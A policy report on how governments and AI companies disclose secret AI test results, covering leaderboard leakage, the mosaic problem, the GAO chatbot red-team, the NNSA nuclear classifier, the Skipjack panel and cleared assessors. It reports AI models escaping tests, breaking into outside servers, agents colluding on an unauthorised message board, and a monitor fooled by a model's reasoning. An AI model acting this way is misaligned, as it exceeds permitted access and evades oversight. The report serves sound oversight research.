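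Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a better rule in *The Ladder* (2015), for machine learning competitions in which entrants could exploit the leaderboard by submitting repeatedly. The organiser publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of five percentage points, an entrant needs ten more right answers in a single submission to see a new score. Changing one answer in the best entry always returns the same score, so the attacker learns almost nothing. Random guessing does not help much either, because a random set of answers gets about 50 of the 200 right. About 6% of random sets reach 60, and only about one in a thousand reaches 70.

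Blum and Hardt proved that the leaderboard stays reasonably accurate even after very many submissions. But their error bound shrinks only with the cube root of the number of questions, so the guarantee is weak for a test with just 200. They also designed their rule to keep a ranking accurate, not to protect a state secret. An agency would do best to combine the rule with a strict limit on submissions.

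The attack would be harder on a classified test than in a competition, where entrants can read the questions. Someone who recovered only the answer key would have a list of 200 letters, which would not help anyone build a weapon. But a developer could use the key to fake a result by training a model to answer in a fixed pattern. A more realistic danger is that a developer submits version after version of a model until one scores just below the threshold. This would not require recovering any answers, and limiting submissions would make it harder too.

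Counting bits also shows only how much of the key a release gives away, not how dangerous the release is. Shevlane and colleagues repeated the old observation that knowing an atomic bomb would work, which is a single bit of information, was worth more to other countries than any detail of the first bombs' design. Officials therefore have a good reason to withhold even a pass or fail if it would reveal a new and dangerous capability. They have a much weaker reason to withhold hacking results, because CAISI and UK AISI already publish leading models' scores on other hacking tests.

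### The mosaic problem

The 2009 order's rule on collections of harmless facts addresses what American officials and courts call the mosaic problem, in which someone pieces a secret together from separate releases. In the best-known example, the journalist Howard Morland worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb, largely from unclassified documents and interviews, for a 1979 article in *The Progressive* magazine. The government obtained an injunction against the article but dropped the case that September, after a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter containing similar information.

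Scores can also reveal more together than separately. If an agency reports that a model answered 140 of 200 questions correctly, then removes one faulty question and reports 139 of 199, readers can tell that the model answered the faulty question correctly. If the agency instead split the 200 questions into ten topics of 20 and published a score for each, the maximum information the results could reveal would rise from 7.65 bits to about 44.

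AI models have made this kind of assembly much faster. *Artificial Intelligence*, a report released by the congressional auditor GAO on 18 November 2026, describes how four widely used AI platforms produced feasible plans for attacks. The platforms combined existing information within hours, which would otherwise take weeks or months. People could use the same models to piece together a secret test from scattered reports, conference talks and job advertisements.

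Shevlane and Dafoe discussed whether researchers should judge a whole strand of work instead of one paper at a time. That would suit an agency, which could keep a list of everything it has released about a test and check each new item against it. But the mosaic argument, that harmless facts can become harmful in combination, is easy to abuse. The legal scholar David Pozen argued in 2005 that agencies could use it to withhold almost any harmless fact, since judges have little basis for disputing what an imagined adversary might combine it with. An official who relies on the argument should at least have to tell a cleared reviewer which other facts would make the withheld one harmful.

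### Three public releases compared

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) had to decide what to publish about a test whose every part was dangerous. In spring 2026, at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, GAO staff secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Two platforms produced information for building and setting off a bomb intended to cause mass casualties. The other two produced plans for attacking the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. Getting each result took less than 12 hours. In every case the platform's safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the staff got past them with common techniques. The staff checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

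GAO withheld its prompts and the attack instructions, as FedScoop reported in *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). It identified the platforms in its results only as A to D. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO assigned the scenarios and the letters at random.

Hiding the platforms' names was sensible. GAO ran only one test on each platform, so naming them would have encouraged a ranking the evidence could not support. It might also have shown an attacker which platform to try first. The arrangement also illustrates the mosaic problem. If two of the companies had mentioned explosives in their published comments, readers would have known that the other two platforms had received the grid scenario.

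Lawmakers learned from the report that none of the four safeguards was reliable, but an alignment researcher learns little about why they failed. The most useful detail came from one company's representatives, who discussed more than 300 prompts with GAO. They said that about a third had received harmless answers and another third refusals, while others had led the model to suggest something less harmful. Comparable figures for all four platforms, with the number of attempts before the first failure, would help researchers measure progress without helping anyone repeat the attack. GAO also confirmed that the plans were feasible, but this does not show how much better an attacker would do with AI than with a search engine.

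All four developers told GAO that their products had improved since the tests. The public can't verify this without the prompts, but GAO could run the same prompts again and publish the new result.

Anthropic released far more in September. It published the results of its experiments and the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could build on the analysis, but it did not name the organisations its models had broken into. The company owned the records, so it did not need a declassification decision.

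The extra detail mattered because Anthropic's first explanation had been wrong, or at least incomplete. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had apparently believed their targets were part of the simulation. By September, it had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. A reader with only the July summary would have thought the remedy was a better-isolated network, but the later assessment showed that the training needed attention too. Anthropic had left some exercises designed to teach appropriate limits out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because employees found that version much more usable. It now regards that decision as a mistake.

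One result is especially useful to other developers. Anthropic ran the incident through a monitoring system that checks a model's actions and reasoning afterwards for sabotage or recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model had written in its reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Someone could try to exploit this weakness, but any developer with a similar monitor can now easily check for it by removing the reasoning.

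Publishing the transcript was riskier because it records the steps of a real attack. A skilled attacker would probably learn little from it, since Mythos 5 needed more than a thousand actions, many of which failed, to get the package online, and PyPI removed it in less than an hour. An agency with a similar transcript from a classified test might have to withhold all of it, but it could run the same experiments internally and publish the percentages.

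If an agency published parts of a transcript, someone would need to check that its deletions were honest. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked the deletions in an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage. It found that they were justified on balance and accurately marked in the public version.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, by contrast, was designed for publication from the start. Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues released it in 2024, in a project led by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge or a building block of it, and experts removed anything too sensitive. The team also used the questions to test an "unlearning" method, which tries to delete hazardous knowledge from a model. The method reduced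 one small open model's biology score from about 64% to 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by only about one point.

Because anyone could use WMDP, other researchers soon found the limits of this method. In 2024, Jakub Łucki and colleagues showed that a small amount of further training restored most of the supposedly deleted knowledge. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed hazardous biology texts from the data before training their models, which then resisted much more extensive attempts to teach them the missing knowledge. Van der Weij and colleagues also used WMDP to study deliberate underperformance. None of these teams needed a security clearance, and they could all compare their results.

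WMDP is now a poor measure of how dangerous a leading model is. GPT-4 already answered about 82% of the biology questions correctly when the benchmark came out, and xAI reported 87% for Grok 4 in 2025, so there is little room left to distinguish stronger models. The questions have been online for more than two years, and developers may have trained on them by accident. O'Brien and colleagues found that models could answer about a third of the biology questions without the relevant knowledge, by using shortcuts such as patterns in the answer options. The benchmark is still useful for comparing a model before and after a change, especially with the questions open to shortcuts removed.

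Nobody outside government can establish how well WMDP's public questions stand in for the classified ones. An agency could test a dozen models on both sets, before and after unlearning, and publish only how closely the results agreed. If scores on both sets fell together, researchers could keep using the public questions with more confidence. If only the WMDP scores fell, researchers would know that unlearning had removed the knowledge tested by the public questions but left the dangerous knowledge in place.

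## How did secret nuclear tests of an AI model produce a safeguard?

In April 2024 the NNSA, the American nuclear weapons agency, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a Top Secret computing environment to find out whether people could misuse it to develop nuclear weapons. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in such an environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, published that November. In August 2025 the company announced that the work had led to a classifier that detects dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. This is the clearest publicly known case of a secret AI test producing a safeguard.

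### From the tests to the filter

Anthropic could not have run these tests well on its own because much of what a tester needs to know about weapon design is Restricted Data. It therefore took Claude to people who had that knowledge, using an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare the model for government use. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and moved on to a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the results, but it told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could do their own testing.

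After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators, signs that separate a conversation about developing a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic said the agency had prepared the list at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to receive it. The list thus served as a tear-line version of the test results. Anthropic has not published the list or made clear whether it is unclassified. But a spokesperson said other companies could easily implement the tool, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, which suggests that not every engineer involved would need a clearance.

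Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier and tested it on synthetic prompts rather than real user conversations, because Anthropic had to protect its users' data and the NNSA had to keep some of its information classified. The NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked whether the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then made corrections and repeated the process.

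| Step | Anthropic to NNSA | NNSA to Anthropic | What each side kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming, from April 2024 | Claude models | Results not made public | NNSA: its classified weapons knowledge |
| Writing the indicators | Nothing disclosed | The list and some example prompts | NNSA: the classified basis for the list |
| Checking the classifier | Its scores on synthetic prompts | Confirmation of the labels, and feedback | Anthropic: users' conversations |
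| Use on real traffic | Nothing disclosed | Nothing disclosed | Anthropic: the flagged conversations |

### What the test results imply

In this preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* pointed out that the classifier passed the remaining 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign. Axios had first reported this error as benign conversations mistaken for harmful ones, and later corrected the story.

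Anthropic did not give the number of prompts of each kind in its announcement, but readers can work out the proportions. All the mistakes were on concerning prompts. If those made up a share *p* of the total, the overall error rate was 5.2% of *p*. That rate was 3.8%, so:

0.052 × *p* = 0.038, which gives *p* ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the prompts must have been concerning. FedScoop reported more than 300 prompts in total. If the total was close to 300 and the percentages cover the whole set, about 219 prompts were concerning and 81 were benign. A slightly larger set fits the published percentages better, because the number of mistakes has to be a whole number. Twelve mistakes in 312 to 319 prompts would fit, with 79 to 90 of the prompts benign.

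The classifier flagged none of the 81 benign prompts, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a false alarm on as many as one benign prompt in 27. If the classifier flags a fraction *f* of such prompts in the long run, the chance of seeing no false alarm in 81 is (1 − *f*)^81, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 3.6%. Anthropic wrote that the result suggested the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but the test was too small to support that.

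The detection rate is also uncertain, because twelve misses in about 230 concerning prompts are compatible with a true miss rate of roughly 3% to 9%.

The false alarm rate matters more than the miss rate in everyday use, because nearly everyone who asks about nuclear subjects has an innocent reason. If users had 100,000 harmless conversations about them and ten dangerous ones, a false alarm rate of 3.6% would mean that the classifier flagged about 3,600 harmless conversations along with nine or ten dangerous ones. At a rate of 0.1%, it would still flag 100 harmless conversations. Testers would need about 3,000 benign prompts without a false alarm to show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1%. Generating that many would be easy, but NNSA staff would need time to check the labels.

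The 96.2% overall accuracy that led the announcement is the least informative of the three figures, because it depends on the mix of prompts. A classifier that never flagged anything would score 27% on Anthropic's test and 99.99% on the imaginary traffic above.

### False alarms on real conversations

Anthropic first used the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier soon wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic corrected these mistakes with a second step called hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. With that extra context, the system correctly classified them as harmless discussions of current events.

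Anthropic did not report the number of false alarms, so outsiders cannot compare the real rate with the 3.6% limit. More synthetic prompts of the same kind might not have revealed the problem. Anthropic described these prompts as clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, whereas real conversations often fell in between. Someone who asks how soon a country could build a nuclear bomb may want to understand a headline, and the wording alone may not show why they are asking.

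The second step reviews only conversations the classifier has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but cannot catch dangerous conversations the classifier missed. On prompts like those in the test, the two steps together can detect at most 94.8% of dangerous conversations, and fewer if the second step clears any by mistake. Anthropic gave no error rate for the second step.

Anthropic offered some evidence that the classifier catches dangerous requests outside the test. The classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts that some of the company's red-teamers, who did not know about it, sent Claude as part of their routine work. These prompts are better evidence than the synthetic ones in one respect, because the red-teamers were not working from the NNSA's examples. But Anthropic did not report how many such prompts they sent or whether any got through. A careful weapon builder would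 also probably be less obvious than a tester.

The share of traffic the classifier covers matters as much as its accuracy, but Anthropic did not disclose it. If the classifier covered a random 20% of conversations, it would have about a 19% chance (0.2 × 0.948) of flagging any one dangerous conversation. A person who held ten such conversations would have roughly an 88% chance of being flagged at least once, assuming each was sampled and classified independently. Repeated attempts therefore make a user more likely to be caught, whereas they help a user get past a filter that only blocks individual requests.

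### Objections to a filter with secret criteria

The NNSA wrote the indicators, supplied the example prompts and decided whether the labels were right. A high score therefore shows that Anthropic built what the agency asked for, not that the indicators would catch a real attempt to develop a weapon. Anthropic also did not say whether the final figures came from prompts it had not used to improve the classifier. If they did not, the classifier would probably do worse on new prompts.

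Outsiders have no good way to settle either question. Much of what AI companies report is hard to check even when it isn't classified. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not independently reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, some of which relied on internal testing frameworks. Researchers can at least run a similar benchmark on the same model, but they cannot see the nuclear classifier's criteria and may not even learn whether it flagged a conversation. Probing it with realistic weapon questions could also look like misuse.

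The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a paper on Executive Order 14409, argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on faith in institutions. The nuclear classifier falls short of that standard. The NNSA's approval is some evidence that the classifier works, because the agency's experts know far more about weapons than any AI company and it had no product to sell. But the agency was checking a tool it had helped design.

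Sceptics can also doubt that the risk the filter addresses is large. A would-be bomb maker needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which no chatbot can supply, and the few governments able to produce them employ their own physicists. A model trained on public text may offer little beyond what is in a good library. The NNSA's results might counter this objection, but the public does not know whether the agency's testers ever got seriously useful help from Claude.

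Anthropic justified the classifier by arguing that developers need to watch closely whether models can provide dangerous technical knowledge as they become more capable, and that nuclear conversations are rare but high-stakes. This argument is reasonable because monitoring conversations adds little burden if a second step clears most of the false alarms, so the risk does not have to be large to justify it. Anthropic did not claim that the classifier had prevented anything, and the argument is not evidence that it has.

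Later documents do not show how large Anthropic thinks the nuclear risk is. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the September report on the tests of those models, has long sections on chemical, biological and hacking risks but none on nuclear risks. Anthropic may consider the nuclear risk smaller, or it may have results it cannot publish.

### Who benefited

Anthropic gained the most, because it received expert guidance that a consultant without access to classified information could not have provided, and it used that guidance in its own product. The NNSA gained monitoring for nuclear misuse on a widely used commercial service without having to handle users' conversations.

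Anthropic's competitors may have benefited too. The company announced that it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It hoped any developer could use the partnership as a blueprint for building similar safeguards with the NNSA. It did not say whether members would receive the list of indicators or only an account of how to work with the agency. A company with the list could build its own classifier fairly quickly, but a company without it would first need its own agreement with the NNSA, which a small developer might struggle to get.

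It is not publicly known whether any other company has adopted the classifier. The Frontier Model Forum now has a group for nuclear risks, but its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* explains that it releases material only after careful expert review, because publications on the subject may spread dangerous information or draw attention to dangerous ideas. A company could therefore adopt the classifier without the public hearing of it. Even if other companies did adopt it, the classifier would not cover open-weight models that people run themselves.

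Public researchers received a method and a few summary figures. The method is useful wherever experts cannot reveal what they know and a company cannot reveal what its users write. A biosecurity laboratory and an AI developer, for example, could copy the exchange almost step by step. The figures offer little help to alignment research, because the classifier monitors the model's conversations without changing the model. Anthropic also published nothing about which approaches got dangerous answers out of Claude, how often they worked, or whether newer versions were less vulnerable to them.

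Anthropic could have given researchers more information without revealing the indicators. It could have shared the number of benign prompts, the rate of false alarms on real traffic and the share of red-teamers' prompts that the classifier missed. These figures all come from Anthropic's side of the classification boundary, and a weapon builder couldn't use them to work out which words to avoid.

### The partnership in 2026

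The testing continued under President Trump, but in early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over military uses of Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use the model for mass domestic surveillance or to fire weapons without human involvement. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reported. He gave them six months to phase it out.

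An NNSA spokesperson said that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). This left unclear whether the nuclear tests would continue. Other parts of the government did not cut the company off completely. In June, the Associated Press described recent cooperation between Anthropic and American agencies to test for weaknesses (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). That story concerned hacking, so it is not evidence that the NNSA was still involved.

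Anthropic already has the indicators and operates the classifier itself, so it could keep the classifier running without the NNSA. Updating the indicators without the NNSA would be much harder. The NNSA based them on a year of testing that began with Claude 3 Sonnet, and Anthropic's models have become far more capable since then. A newer model might help a weapon builder in ways that the older ones could not, such as by carrying out long technical calculations, and the indicators may not cover this kind of help. Somebody with the NNSA's knowledge would have to test the newer model to find out.

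## Who can check findings that the public cannot see?

A few trusted outsiders can check a secret finding by examining the evidence and telling the public what they think. The US government tried this in 1993 with an NSA cipher called Skipjack. It published the cipher five years later, so we can compare the outsiders' verdict with what other people found.

### Five experts and a secret cipher

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an encryption chip, Clipper, for telephones and other devices. The chip used Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had classified as Secret. Two escrow agents would each hold half of every chip's key, so that police with legal authority could listen in. Critics could not tell whether the cipher was strong or had a back door, and the president promised to let respected outsiders examine it. NIST invited eleven experts, who would need security clearances, and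 six declined.

The other five worked for Sandia National Laboratories, Georgetown University and three companies. They first met on 21 June and reported on 28 July. A full evaluation would have taken many years of work, so they concentrated on how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. Skipjack's designer explained each feature to them. Dorothy Denning of Georgetown ran statistical tests on an NSA supercomputer with help from the agency's programmers. Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993), in *SKIPJACK Review*, reached three conclusions:

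1. Trying every key would not be a significant risk for 30 to 40 years. Skipjack's 80-bit key was 24 bits longer than that of DES, and each extra bit doubles the work. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, breaking Skipjack would cost as much in 36 years as breaking DES did in 1993.
2. There was no significant risk of a shortcut, meaning an attack much faster than trying every key.
3. The cipher would remain strong even if its design became public.

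The panel was right about the second and third points, as far as anyone outside government knows. Nobody has published a practical shortcut against the full cipher. The first conclusion was weaker, because the panel treated DES as safe simply because no one had demonstrated a break, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine broke it five years later. NIST stopped approving Skipjack for encrypting new data after 2010.

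The best-known flaw in Clipper was in a part of the system that the panel had left for a later report. Each chip sent a field of data from which police could recover the key to a conversation, and a 16-bit checksum was supposed to expose fake fields. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed, without needing to know how Skipjack worked, that a user could generate random fields until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average. The encryption would then still work, but police could not recover the key.

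### What open study added

The government declassified the Skipjack cipher on 24 June 1998. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues published their first notes on it the next day, in *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (1998). By 2 July they could use a personal computer to break, in seconds, a version that lacked just three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations, which combine two strings bit by bit. In 1999 three of them announced an attack on 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds.

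This attack used a difference that can never appear, whereas ordinary differential cryptanalysis looks for differences that appear unusually often. Skipjack splits each 64-bit block into four words. If two messages differ only in the second word as they enter round 5, their fourth words must be identical after round 16. But if the same messages differ only in the first word after round 28, their fourth words must have differed after round 16. Both cannot be true, so the correct key never produces both differences. The attacker tries possible keys on many pairs of messages and discards every key that would produce this combination, until few remain.

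The attack was far from practical. Against Skipjack without its first round, the attack in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) needed 2³⁴ chosen messages, more than two exabytes of memory and about 2⁷⁸ steps, when there are only 2⁸⁰ keys to try. But it showed the public that the full cipher was one round away from a theoretical break. The panel had tested the full cipher against differential cryptanalysis and correctly reported that it held, but did not say how many rounds it had to spare.

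Biham and colleagues also used the method to improve the best known attacks on two other ciphers, IDEA and Khufu. Researchers working in the open also made mistakes. A second team's attack on 28 rounds turned out not to work, but another cryptographer found the error in 2001 and published it.

Biham and Shamir, who published differential cryptanalysis in 1990, could not have served on the panel because they worked in Israel and the NSA had barred foreign nationals from seeing Skipjack.

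Skipjack is a single case, and the NSA presumably offered a cipher it was confident in. Still, it suggests that a short review by cleared experts can rule out sabotage and gross weakness, but is less likely to discover how close a design is to failing. An AI panel would have a harder job. The Skipjack panel could review a long record of attacks by dozens of NSA evaluators, many of whom had worked on the cipher for at least a year, while officials testing a new AI model under Executive Order 14409 may have only 30 days.

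### Cleared assessors for AI models

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which examine how someone else ran a test and whether the results support the conclusions, from robustness assessments, which apply independent methods. The Skipjack panel did mostly confirmatory assessment and a little robustness assessment.

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published Mingyan Liu's proposal for cleared outside assessors under the order. Liu objects that the NSA both helps to write the classified benchmark and decides alone which models pass the threshold. Nobody outside the agency would catch a mistake, whether it delayed a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. Liu wants the Pentagon to bring in federally funded research and development centres, which are institutes that universities or nonprofits run with government money. The four candidates,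 which already have secure buildings and cleared staff, are parts of MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University.

The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* reproduces the plan. A developer would give a centre access to its model under a confidentiality agreement. The centre would run the classified tests in an isolated environment, keep complete logs and send its sponsor a classified report. For each standard, the report would state whether the model exceeded the threshold or that this could not be determined. The NSA's director would still make the final decision. Liu estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. Even the lowest of these figures is twice CAISI's yearly allocation.

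The centres' contracts restrict outside work, which would make them independent of AI developers but not of the government. Agencies carrying out the order sponsor all four, and the NSA itself sponsors the candidate at the Institute for Defense Analyses. A centre that repeatedly told the NSA its benchmark was poor would be criticising one of its funders.

The plan also has the centres test models against the benchmark without judging whether the benchmark itself is good. Because their reports would be classified, the public would learn less than it did from the Skipjack panel. Asking each centre to publish a short opinion on the benchmark's quality would be a simple remedy for both problems.

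A different sponsor might help. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a centre of the same type for the Commerce Department, which does not hack foreign networks. The centre would still need the NSA's permission to see the benchmark.

Outsiders have already done such checks without a government sponsor. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI invited the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and some 700 had joined the attack. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026).

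That is much faster and more detailed than anything the government has published about its tests. But OpenAI chose its investigators, and the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticises the industry for relying on assessors that companies select. A company can stop inviting assessors who embarrass it, just as an agency can stop funding a centre.

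No assessor can settle how much risk is acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that Americans historically set such limits through elected representatives and regulators, even during the Cold War. They draw on the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who thought that the technical expert's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. Starr recommended a limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, but he offered it for others to debate.

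Their historical account is more accurate for power reactors than for nuclear weapons. In 1968, a Pentagon official set the limits on the risk of accidental nuclear explosions in a letter, but Congress was later able to publish those limits and ask whether they were strict enough. Congress cannot do the same for an AI threshold that officials keep secret.

### Classified annexes and congressional auditors

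A report with an unclassified body and a classified annex gives the public at least part of the evidence. The Drell panel's report on nuclear weapons took this form, and its public part was specific enough for Congress to debate. The Senate's 1978 summary on DES, by contrast, left critics unable to check its conclusion. How much the public learns depends largely on who writes the unclassified body, because an agency that writes both parts can put every awkward result in the annex. Outside experts who have read everything and will sign the public version, as Drell's panel did, are a reasonable protection against this.

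Officials could also publish a rough test alongside the classified one. Tech Policy Press points to export controls on hardware, which use public measures such as processor speed. Developers could use a public test based on computing power or capability to judge whether to expect a review, while the red-teaming benchmarks stayed classified. Some developers would build models that fall just below the public threshold, so officials would have to update it often and keep the right to test models close to it.

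GAO, Congress's auditor, has staff with security clearances and has no stake in the result. Even without being expert hackers, its auditors could check whether the NSA used the same threshold for every company, kept complete records, and repeated a test after a developer said it had fixed the problem.

GAO would have difficulty getting access to classified findings. It tested four chatbots this year without anyone's permission because they were public products. It can sue most agencies that refuse to give it records, but not over activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence, and the NSA could claim that its benchmark draws on those activities. GAO also depends on Congress to request audits. David Walker, then its head, told a Senate hearing in 2008 that GAO still had space at the NSA but did not use it because the intelligence committees were not requesting audits.

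### What the freedom of information suit has revealed

Protect Democracy asked four agencies on 7 August for the voluntary framework that officials had just finished under the order. It also requested the list of "trusted partners" who get early access to models, the terms for taking part in Gold Eagle and the legal authority for both schemes. It did not ask for the benchmark or the threshold. By the end of August, two of the agencies, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau, had not acknowledged the request, according to a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026). The group sued on 1 September.

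The White House science office soon released 132 pages. Marcus found that almost all of the text was blacked out. The first page showed that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

On 30 October the government withheld another 60 pages entirely, but it had to list them. The list was more informative than the 132 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes what it contains:

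| Records withheld | Date | Pages | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a 2015 cybersecurity law; internal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | Internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers about trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; business confidentiality |

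The public now knows that the framework is only seven pages long and that officials were clearing trusted partners five weeks before they finished it. The government pointed to the draft order for the legal authority behind the two schemes, but withheld the draft as internal advice. None of the records on the list appears to contain Gold Eagle's terms.

The national security claim is surprising because that exemption covers only properly classified information. In August, The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. A White House official quoted in the Protect Democracy complaint also implied that the framework was unclassified. Either officials classified some of the framework later or the August accounts were wrong. The 2009 order lets an agency classify a document after someone has requested it, but only if a senior official takes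 part in or directs the decision for each document.

The government's letter also warned of "grave damage to national security", a phrase that matches none of the order's three levels of harm. This may just be careless wording, but a judge could fairly ask which level the government meant. Judges can read withheld records in private, though they usually defer to agencies on national security. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by early November.

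Even a complete victory would reveal the scheme's rules but not its findings. The rules still matter for checking those findings. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to American models, and the public would lose its most open government tester.

### The bills before Congress

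None of the three main proposals to regulate advanced AI was law in early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ on how much the government could demand:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
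- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would need 18 months to start.

Moving the lead to Commerce would avoid the NSA's conflict of interest. Evaluators inside companies would help most with alignment, because they could see how a model behaved during training and read ordinary test records, most of which are unclassified. The Federation of American Scientists noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for independent evaluators inside the leading laboratories.

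Evaluators who share an office with developers for years may start to think like them, and they help outsiders only if they can publish their findings. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission offers a workable model. It has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. It moves them between plants periodically, publishes their safety reports and withholds most details of security inspections. An AI regulator could likewise publish what its evaluators learned about reckless or deceptive behaviour and keep the attack methods confidential.

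### What a clearance costs a researcher

Most of these checks need outsiders who are willing to hold clearances, and six of the eleven experts invited to study Skipjack were unwilling to. Pre-publication review can delay a cleared researcher's papers indefinitely, and the reviewing agency may be the one the papers criticise. Cautious researchers may also avoid related subjects because they can no longer prove that an idea came from open sources. For someone who publishes several alignment papers a year, these constraints could outweigh the value of the secret findings.

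Nationality excludes many others, because ordinarily only American citizens can get a clearance. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 only 37% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in the United States, while 38% had earned them in China. Some of these researchers have since become citizens, but a cleared panel would still draw on a much smaller pool than an academic conference does.

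Cleared advisers also depend on a sponsor. JASON, a group of academic scientists who have studied secret problems for the government since 1960, has lost its sponsor twice. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency dropped the group after JASON refused to accept members the agency had chosen. Another Pentagon office took over the contract but ended it in 2019, and the NNSA stepped in temporarily. JASON survived because it was well known and had supporters in several departments, advantages that a new panel of alignment researchers would not have.

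### Confirming a warhead without seeing it

Some checks require less trust in people. Disarmament inspectors face a problem much like the one in AI testing. They need to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real warhead, but the host country cannot let them learn its design. In a 2014 *Nature* paper, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution based on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

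1. The inspector chooses a template, for example a warhead taken at random from a deployed missile. The host then presents a second object and declares that it is the same type.
2. Each object will stand between a neutron source and an array of detectors. The detectors contain tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. A plain count of the bubbles at each position would reveal the design.
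3. The host therefore loads the detectors in advance with the opposite pattern. Suppose both sides have agreed on a total of 10,000 bubbles. If a real warhead would add 3,000 at some position, the host secretly loads 7,000 there.
4. The host prepares two identical arrays. The inspector decides at random which one goes behind the template and which behind the other object.
5. After the exposure, the inspector counts the bubbles. A genuine warhead gives about 10,000 at every position. Both sides knew that number beforehand, so the inspector learns nothing about the design.

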